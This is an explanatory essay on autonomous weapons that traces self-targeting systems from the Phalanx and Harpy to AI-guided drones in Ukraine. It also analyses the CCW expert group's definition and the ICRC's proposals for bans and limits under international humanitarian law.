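# The gradual development of autonomous weapons and the meaning of human control

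## Autonomous weapons, targeting and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. To engage a target means to apply force to it, usually by firing at it or striking it. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships from incoming missiles since 1980, searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result with no input from its operator during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out that weapons like this have mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning and better sensors are now widening the range of targets and places.

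Governments argue over these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which 128 states decide by consensus. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text on autonomous weapons. Even governments that disagree about new rules agree that people should stay in control in some sense. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September 2026 at which Austria called for treaty negotiations and Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, yet both supported human control. Russia added that each state should decide for itself what form that control takes. The standard is usually called *meaningful human control*, meaning that people must understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. Most of the dispute is about what that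 requires in practice.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy rocket launcher somewhere along a stretch of road. It first has to find the launcher, using a camera or radar to pick out an object against the background. It then has to identify the object as a launcher rather than, say, a lorry of about the same length. Next it selects this object over other possible targets. In a planned NATO operation, staff do this through a series of lists, nominating candidates, checking that each is a lawful target and ranking them, until a commander approves the final list. Then someone decides to attack, the weapon engages, and the army assesses whether the strike destroyed the launcher and what else it hit. When a target turns up unexpectedly, officers go through much the same steps faster, with less time to learn about it.

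Machines can already do part of the work at every stage of targeting. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses recognition software to find and classify objects in video and satellite images. Other software reportedly ranks targets. Homing missiles have long steered themselves in the final stage of an engagement. But Sari says no existing system covers the whole sequence, and he doubts that a weapon in the field could do so soon. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible is hard to automate, and a munition carries far less computing power than a headquarters.

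In the autonomous weapons that matter today, people choose a kind of target and an area. The weapon then searches the area and attacks when what it senses matches a *target profile*. A target profile is the sensor pattern, such as a radar signal, a shape or a heat signature, that the weapon treats as a target. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. The Harpy compares the radar emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval.

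The decision step changes most. In the launcher example, a commander approves an attack on a particular object. With the Harpy, the match replaces that approval, and the last human decision is to launch. Peys (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* that the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise timing of the strike.

### In the loop, on the loop, and outside the category

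A weapon with a *human in the loop* attacks only after a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* attacks unless a person stops it in time. Some writers add a third arrangement, *out of the loop*, for weapons that run without human intervention once switched on. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, treats the difference between the last two as one of degree, which seems right. A commander can turn off an automatic sentry gun, and operators can override the Phalanx, but a person watches and reacts far more slowly than either machine. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still autonomous. It can complete an attack alone, and whether a person could have stopped it depends on how many seconds they had.

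A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. This is still true when software flies the aircraft or draws a box around a vehicle on the screen, because the software cannot attack what it has marked. Whether a weapon uses AI does not determine whether it is autonomous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), notes that an autonomous weapon can work by simple fixed rules, and that AI can assist a human operator without being able to act on anything it detects.

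Software that recommends targets is a harder case. Israel's military reportedly uses Habsora ("the Gospel") to propose bombing targets in Gaza. The system cross-checks phone, image and location data and passes suggestions to analysts. Sari distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision stands between their output and any use of force. This distinction works well enough in law, since the rules on weapons usually do not cover an analyst's software, but it is a less reliable guide to who is in control. Sari notes that automation can reduce the operator's role to confirming the software's suggestions. Even then, the software would not count as an autonomous weapon under his distinction.

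Sources disagree about whether landmines count as autonomous weapons. UNODA includes them among weapons with autonomous functions because they can detonate with no operator present. Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine reacts to a footstep or a vehicle but does not compare possible targets. The GGE has in practice left them to a separate CCW protocol on mines and booby-traps.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

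International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its duties fall on states and people, never on machines. States included this point in the *Rolling text* (2025), the December working draft of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Most of the argument concerns three duties.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the first group. For example, they may attack a rocket launcher but not a lorry carrying steel pipes, even if the two look alike on radar.

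*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A single launcher beside a full apartment block may therefore be unlawful to attack, even though the rule would allow an attack on the same launcher in an empty field.

*Precautions* are the steps that planners must take before an attack to verify the target and spare civilians. If a launcher is about to leave a village and threatens nobody in the meantime, waiting an hour to attack it is a precaution.

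Autonomous weapons make it hard to say when anyone verifies the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. Someone who sends a missile at a launcher they have already located can do this before firing, but someone who sends a weapon to look for launchers cannot fully do so, because there is no particular object to check at launch. Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular object, since knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military does not establish whether the thing in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He finds support in the *Dragomir Milošević* case, in which appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal refused to let the character of a whole zone justify attacks within it, and asked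 whom the attackers had targeted in specific incidents.

On this view, verification continues after activation, and part of it has to happen through the machine's matching of what it detects to a target profile. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with the Geneva Conventions, holds that the operator must finish verifying before launch. If Sari is right about what must be verified and the ICRC is right about when, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully send a weapon to search for a class of targets, except perhaps where the attacker can be confident that nothing else in the area would fit the profile. Sari avoids this result by rejecting the ICRC's position on timing.

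An operator who has not finished verifying the target at launch cannot have finished assessing proportionality either, because weighing civilian harm against military gain requires knowing that the target is military.

Before a new weapon is used in battle, Article 36 of the same Protocol also requires the state developing or acquiring it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reminded GGE delegates that these reviews are already a legal obligation. That is true for parties to the Protocol. Turkey has not joined it and accepted the GGE's language on reviews only to the extent of its own obligations. The United States, also outside the Protocol, reviews weapons under its own military regulations. A review covers a type of weapon and its expected uses, so a commander still has to judge each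 attack. Software also complicates the timing of reviews, because an update can change what the weapon treats as a target. Under the December 2025 draft, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

### Paragraph 25

Delegates spent years debating which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2025) records the provisional wording of November 2024, under which a weapon qualified if it could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. The May 2025 wording dropped "identify", and the December wording restored it and joined all three tasks, identifying, selecting and engaging, with "and". Under the December wording, a weapon falls outside the definition if a person does any one of these tasks, even if that person approves everything the machine proposes. States that opposed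 "or" feared it would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully.

The draft of 18 December 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Group adopted the final version as a working description in paragraph 25 of a report, not a treaty, dated 4 September 2026. The Chair had stopped the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the final wording as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" which "is capable of identifying,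 selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Shortly before the adoption, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings on which the Group had proceeded, which are recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. The test is what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or its designers' purpose. The Group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them. A maker therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by calling it defensive. A weapon that can be switched between "ask first" and "attack on a match" would seem to belong in the category in either setting.

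Capability also settles the dispute over the word "lethal". In the 1 September debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel and Greece wanted the definition to include lethal force, while Belgium worried that this would exclude less-than-lethal weapons and cyber weapons. On the Chair's reading, a weapon that can kill stays within the definition even when its user only destroys an empty vehicle, but one that cannot kill anyone is probably outside it.

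The paragraph has an exception, which the Chair explained that evening. A weapon falls outside the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. His example of a group was a particular formation that those people had identified. If they have only named a class of targets, and the system works out which members of the class to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. Three days earlier, Norway had said that "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, whereas "enemy vehicles" is a class. Norway also thought that three fighters, each chosen individually but in different parts of the battlefield, would not make a specific group. The Chair's statement does not require the targets to be close together, so that case remains unclear.

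The exception is hard to reconcile with the capability test. If officers fire a radar-homing missile at one air-defence radar they have located, people have chosen the target. If they release the same missile, with the same software, to search an area for any radar of that type, the missile selects the target itself. Its capability brings it within the definition, but the way people use it in a given attack can exclude it. Whether a particular strike involved an autonomous weapon therefore depends on what the operators knew when they launched it, which an inspection of the hardware will not reveal.

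Sari objects that replacing "functionally integrated" with "operating together" could bring more components within the definition of an autonomous weapon. The old phrase excluded components such as a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery that could fire without it. Under the new phrase, if any of several sensors in a network might supply the data for a strike, each could count as part of the weapon because it is *capable* of contributing, and each might then need an Article 36 review. The Chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari doubts this, and he has the better case on the wording alone.

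The American definition is older and shorter. It dates from a 2012 Defense Department directive, as Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* notes, and the current 2023 edition covers any weapon system which "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not list "identify" separately or mention death, so on its face it covers more than paragraph 25. The directive classifies systems as *semi-autonomous* if they engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This resembles the GGE's exception, but the American category depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. The two approaches agree on a missile that officers fire at a radar they have located. They can differ earlier, when officials classify a weapon that could search for targets itself but that its makers intend only for targets picked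 by an operator. The United States can call that weapon semi-autonomous, while on the Chair's reading its capability already places it within paragraph 25.

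## How self-targeting weapons grew out of defensive systems

Navies automated first because anti-ship missiles left their crews too little time to respond. A typical missile of the 1970s flew at about 300 metres a second, a few metres above the waves, so a ship's radar might first detect it some 20 kilometres away, about a minute before impact. Once the missile came within the roughly 1.5 kilometres at which a Phalanx gun can hit it, the crew had five seconds left, which is too short for anyone to notice a blip, judge it and get permission to fire.

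### Ship guns and air defences

The Phalanx runs the whole engagement as a loop, from detection to what the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) calls kill assessment. A search radar scans the air around the ship, and a computer checks whether each object is approaching, how fast, and whether its course could bring it into the ship. A second radar locks on to the most urgent object, and the gun fires. This radar then tracks both the shells and the missile, measures how far the shells are missing by, and adjusts the aim until the two paths meet. When the missile breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search begins again.

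The Phalanx never identifies the object. It has no equipment for telling friend from enemy, so a friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship at the wrong speed could also meet its criteria. Crews manage this risk in advance by setting the speed and course limits and deciding when to switch the gun to automatic. They can also make it wait for a command. The gun covers a small circle around the ship and stays active until someone turns it off. The number of strikes is limited by its ammunition, about 1,550 rounds in a current gun, which it fires in about 20 seconds.

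A later version of the Phalanx, the Block 1B, gave operators a role again for some targets. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. This model can also fire at helicopters and fast surface craft, and identification makes sense here because a fast boat, unlike an incoming missile, may be carrying fishermen. The automatic sequence also spread to other weapons. The US Army uses the Phalanx on land against rockets and mortar shells, and NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, notes that SeaRAM combines the Phalanx's sensors with a missile launcher to reach beyond the gun's range.

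Aegis, the American air defence system that entered service in 1983, controls missiles that can reach well over 100 kilometres. Airliners fly within that range, so its crews can choose how much to delegate. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, describes four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, people carry out each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit a target and a person decides whether to do so. Auto SM automates more of the procedure, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. Auto-Special is the only mode in which Aegis fires at anything that meets the crew's criteria unless someone stops it.

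The crew writes those criteria beforehand as rules about speed, height, heading and similar traits. In Auto-Special, Aegis takes over choosing which of many approaching objects to attack, in what order and with which missile. The mode is meant for attacks by more missiles than people could handle one at a time. A ship can therefore go from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop within an afternoon, with no change to its hardware. Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defence system, offers a similar choice between semi-automatic and automatic operation. Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft, and an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner.

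*Warfare* groups Israel's Iron Dome with the Phalanx. These weapons react to something already coming towards them or the people they protect. The attacker has in effect chosen the time and place, which limits the mistakes the machine can make.

### Weapons that search

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, removed that limit. Air forces wanted to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, but a radar crew that sees a missile coming can switch off the radar, wait and move. An ordinary radar-homing missile flies for only a few minutes, so it works best against a radar whose location is already known and that keeps transmitting. The Harpy can circle for hours and dive on the radar when it transmits. Keeping the radar off also helps the attacker, because the crew then cannot guide missiles at aircraft.

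People still decide which radar signatures go into the Harpy's library, where it searches and when it takes off. Fuel limits how long it can search, and each drone can strike only once. It may select a radar hours after launch. Its narrow target profile gives civilians some protection, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. The profile does not protect people near a radar, because a matching radar would qualify as a target even on the roof of a hospital.

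Armies and navies adopted self-targeting weapons unevenly. From the early 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern to find Soviet warships beyond the horizon. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without having fired it in combat.

The next change was to target people. In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, and the army tried it there in 2010. Its cameras and heat sensors pick out a moving person, and it can demand a password before a machine gun opens fire. The gun was attractive because guarding a long border takes many soldiers, who get tired and bored. It stays in one place and watches ground that nobody is supposed to enter, so location is the main thing that distinguishes intruders from civilians, but it doesn't show whether an intruder is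 a soldier, a defector or someone trying to surrender.

Some accounts say the SGR-A1 has an automatic mode that lets it fire without approval. But a company spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but not fire. If the spokesman was right, the gun's software only identifies people for a guard, and the SGR-A1 is not an autonomous weapon. It is not known to have shot anyone.

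### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, led many people to believe that an autonomous weapon had already hunted human beings. In spring 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that explodes on its target. The Panel said that users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

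That statement describes how the weapons were programmed. The Panel does not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or say that one killed anybody. Its text also groups the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted drones and "other loitering munitions", and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator watching a screen. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, though its own marketing had advertised an autonomous mode. Wreckage can prove that the weapon was in Libya, but the published evidence does not show which mode its users chose.

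If the Panel was right, the Kargu-2 selected its own targets, as the Harpy did, but they were vehicles and people instead of radars. Fighters and military vehicles are far easier than radars to confuse with civilians and civilian vehicles, which have similar shapes. People would still have chosen the area and the time, and each drone could strike only once.

### Jamming and the locked target

The war in Ukraine supplied much better evidence and a different reason for the next steps. Its most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by radio through video goggles and crashes into the target. Jammers block the radio link with noise, and soldiers on both sides put portable ones on vehicles and positions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for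 the Washington think tank, puts the radius of these Russian jammers at about 200 to 300 metres. The pilot therefore tends to lose the link just as the drone reaches its target. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can cut the signal as the drone descends.

One remedy is to control the drone through a trailing optical fibre, which makes it immune to jamming. Russia invested heavily in these drones, but the fibre can snag and has become expensive. The Kyiv Independent puts the price of a 50-kilometre spool at around $2,500, up from about $300, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

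The other remedy is *terminal guidance*, software that steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has picked the target. In the VGI-9, a widely used system described by CSIS, the pilot flies to the area and searches for a target using an enlarged image in the corner of the screen. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise-control function holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software flies the drone into it, though the pilot can make small corrections if the link survives. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told CSIS that its module costs about $50 to $100, which helps explain why software could spread faster than cable.

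A Bumblebee drone flew such an attack near Borysivka, according to *New York Times* reporting reproduced in *Ukranian Drones*. Manually controlled drones had missed a building that Russian soldiers were using. The Bumblebee lost its link, stayed fixed on the building, adjusted its own heading and speed, and exploded against an outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone. People had chosen the building, and the software controlled only the drone's approach.

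To keep a lock, the software stores the appearance of one patch of the image and finds the same patch in the next frame, so it can follow a truck without having a category for trucks. The lock can slip onto something similar nearby, but the software does not search for other trucks. A drone that finds its own target needs a detector, trained on many examples, that compares the camera image with a list of categories. Someone must also have specified which categories to attack and how close a match has to be. The typical mistake of such a drone is to identify a civilian van as a military one, and this can happen anywhere in the area it searches.

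Many current systems contain both kinds of software. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module can detect targets from a kilometre away, including infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks, and can operate autonomously out to 3 kilometres. When a system has a detector, the software draws boxes around the objects it detects, and the pilot still selects the target, but from among those objects.

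Longer recognition range also puts more time between the human decision and the strike. CSIS reports that software could once recognise targets from about 300 metres, but now does so from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, an FPV drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the target vehicle during that time. This loss of control is short compared with the hours of a Harpy flight, but it happens in places with more civilians than the open sea.

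### What guidance adds

Autonomous guidance raises the share of drone strikes that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to the usual estimate. CSIS bases this estimate on interviews, and says that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Some of those companies sell the guidance. No published test seems to compare similar drones against similar targets with and without it.

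How much guidance raises the hit rate depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. CSIS puts the unguided rate at 10 to 15 percent for most cheap FPV missions, but 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for hand-flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a former Slovak officer's own count from six months with a Ukrainian FPV team, which hit on 43 percent of sorties, or 20 to 30 percent counting the missions it turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Guidance might make a novice hit four or five times as often, but it would not have doubled the rate of Jajcay's team.

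Jajcay's breakdown of failures gives a rough check on the estimate. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. If guidance had saved all of those drones and they had all hit, the rate would have been 74 percent, within the 70 to 80 percent range that CSIS reports. That is an upper limit, because software cannot fix a warhead that fails to explode, which happened in about a tenth of sorties. The CSIS range is therefore believable when a pilot locks on to a large target from outside the jammer's range, but it is probably too high as an average across all the missions commanders give FPV drones. CSIS also notes that guided drones tend to hit a tank but often miss its weak point, which may disable the tank without destroying it.

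Even a smaller gain matters to Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. Officials told CSIS that their central aim was to get soldiers out of direct combat. According to Jajcay, a standard Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks and proficiency takes months. CSIS says soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, and that one or two guided drones can often do what previously took eight or nine. Autonomous guidance can also react faster than a remote pilot. CSIS mentions control delays of two to three seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

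Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. It is unclear whether the military met that goal, but the use of AI guidance grew quickly. According to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), large-scale use began on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, when the fixed-wing drones began hitting Russian supply convoys.

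In the first half of 2026, people still chose the target in most attacks. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes machine vision operating over the final several hundred metres. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) likewise found that pilots flew the drones by hand until then.

Long-range drones also came to automate the final approach, but they began with navigation. Planners choose a refinery or an airfield in advance, and the drone must cross a belt of jamming along the border to reach it. It works out where it is by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. In 2025 CSIS found that the final approach of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit many Russian refineries, was still mainly manual. A year later Ukraine's defence ministry described onboard systems that take control for the final approach and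 identify military equipment in live video, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones use the new guidance for the older job of air defence. Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones became too numerous for traditional air defences, as Vernon explains in *Fighting for Survival*, and Ukrainians adapted racing drones to ram them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* estimates that about 28 percent of the strike drones Russia launched that month still hit something.

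Pilots flew the first interceptors by hand from August 2025. Maria Varenikova, quoted by JL (2026), reported in the *New York Times* that there were dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. In these strikes, the weapon locks on and completes the attack without further human input. Russia launches thousands of Shaheds, so these strikes cannot yet have accounted for much of the defence.

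A weapon that locks onto the wrong target in the air is less likely to kill a civilian than one that does so on a road, although falling wreckage can still do harm. That makes it tempting to remove the pilot from air defence altogether. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it eventually wants sentry drones that wait in front of a trench, detect an incoming FPV drone and launch by themselves. They would protect infantry much as the automated Phalanx gun protects ships. In early 2025 these drones were still a plan, several stages away.

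### Targets that drones find themselves

In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, still judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that such drones needed an operator to identify the target. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that Ukraine had already tried doing without one. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 in which ten drones flew to the front, cut their links, and searched for targets in a "Terminator mode". He told *New Scientist* that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

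The evidence for this is weak. The drones sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy says piloted drones sent over afterwards showed a couple of dead Russian soldiers, but something else could have killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal says the test would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, but that overlooks the Panel's report on Libya.

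The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The reference publisher Janes describes the drone's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Neither statement establishes whether a person approves each truck as a target. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers say that the Bumblebee can pick a target out of a stored set and attack it with or without a pilot. Under the Chair's capability test, either drone would count as an autonomous weapon if it can do all this alone.

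Russia added AI elements first to the Lancet loitering munition, then to a drone called the B2U, and then to the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He expects the Shahed to follow. The AI version of the Molniya has a camera and a computer but no control antenna. It therefore has no link to jam and emits no radio signal that would give it away, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

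On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone chose its own final target. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals, and it had no antenna for communicating with an operator. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer whose unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code that, the investigators said, showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe operators programmed the drones to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, where the software would look for something like a propane tank.

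This evidence is much stronger than that from Libya or Chasiv Yar, because an operator cannot have remotely approved the target of a drone without an antenna. But it still comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniyas, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three Ukrainians. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

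It is unclear how much the machine decided. People chose the petrol station, so the software was not to blame for sending a bomb to a place full of civilians. According to The Insider, the drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. The definition agreed in Geneva does not settle the case either. If the station was the target, people had determined it and the drone only picked the point to aim at, so the strike may fall under the exception. If each tank counts as a target, people had specified only a class of targets and the machine chose which one to hit.

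Ukraine says that Russia has been testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. The former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was also testing, in occupied Crimea, systems that select targets independently. As of August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

| Step | What the machine newly decides | What people still decide | Main reason |
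|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, 1980 | Which approaching object to shoot, and when to stop | Speed and course limits, when to switch it on; range and magazine limit the rest | Seconds to react |
| Aegis in Auto-Special, 1980s | Order of attack among many objects, and which missile to use | Criteria, mode and duration; a person can stop it | Too many missiles at once |
| Harpy, around 1990 | Which radar to attack, where and when | Radar types, search area, launch time; fuel limits duration; one strike per drone | Radars that switch off and move |
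| SGR-A1, trial in 2010 | Which person to treat as an intruder; accounts differ on firing | Site, hours of operation and, by the company's account, every shot | Too few guards |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 (autonomous use unproven) | Which vehicle or person to attack | Area and launch time; one strike per drone | No need for a radio link |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine, widespread from 2025 | The path over the last stretch | The particular target; one strike per drone | Jamming, few skilled pilots |
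| AI-assisted interceptors, from late 2025 | The final approach to a flying drone | When to launch and which drone to chase | Mass drone attacks |
| AI version of the Molniya, 2026 | Which object at the site to hit | The site, the kinds of object and the launch time; one strike per drone | Jamming and detection |

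## The case for banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban several of the newer autonomous weapons and leave most of the older ones in use. It writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the "aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to stop the use of the worst.

Many governments want a treaty of this kind. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and more than 70 that are ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico suggested what a treaty should contain in 2021. A few days before the existing treaty's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons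 Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### Two bans and a set of limits

The fullest statement of the proposal is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). On the ICRC's reading of the law, an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so that person must be confident that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time before it stops, would be lawful. An officer who sends a weapon along a road to look for a rocket launcher has to consider everything else it might find there. The ICRC wants to ban the weapons for which it thinks nobody can have this confidence. It wants to restrict the rest, reducing the number of possible strikes until the person activating the weapon can be confident that all of them would be lawful.

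The first ban covers unpredictable weapons. Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon works and what it will do. They need to know what its sensors measure, what its target profile contains, and how darkness, bad weather or enemy decoys might mislead it. The ICRC says that using the weapon without that knowledge amounts to firing blind. It is most worried about software that keeps learning after launch and about swarms, whose behaviour emerges from many interactions. But it also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to software that changes in use. A treaty would need to be clearer, because read literally, this wording could cover almost any drone that recognises objects with a camera, even if its software is fixed and testers have measured its error rate.

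The second ban covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty language that would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any others whose target profile represents people. The ban would protect soldiers as well as civilians. It would not cover a weapon that attacks tanks, even though the crew may die, because the target profile represents the tank. The ICRC also fears that police forces would acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when it detects a match to its target profile can hardly determine whether those conditions are met.

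All other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military *by nature*. An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature. A hill may become a target because of where it stands, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there.

The ICRC explains the restriction with the example of a civilian bus. If an army uses the bus to move soldiers, the enemy may lawfully attack it during the journey. Once the soldiers get off and the bus returns to carrying passengers, it is a civilian object again, but its shape and heat signature have not changed. Someone who launches a weapon against buses of that type cannot know whether the one it hits will be carrying soldiers or civilians. A tank's status is much less likely to change between launch and strike. Earlier GGE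 drafts contained this restriction, but the one circulated in July 2026 did not, so the ICRC asked delegates to add a requirement that use be "restricted to military objectives by nature".

Under the restriction the ICRC supports, an army could no longer send autonomous weapons to search for the converted pickups and ordinary lorries that carry many soldiers and supplies. The ICRC accepts this military disadvantage because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks.

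The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike, but it gives no figures for these limits. It would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

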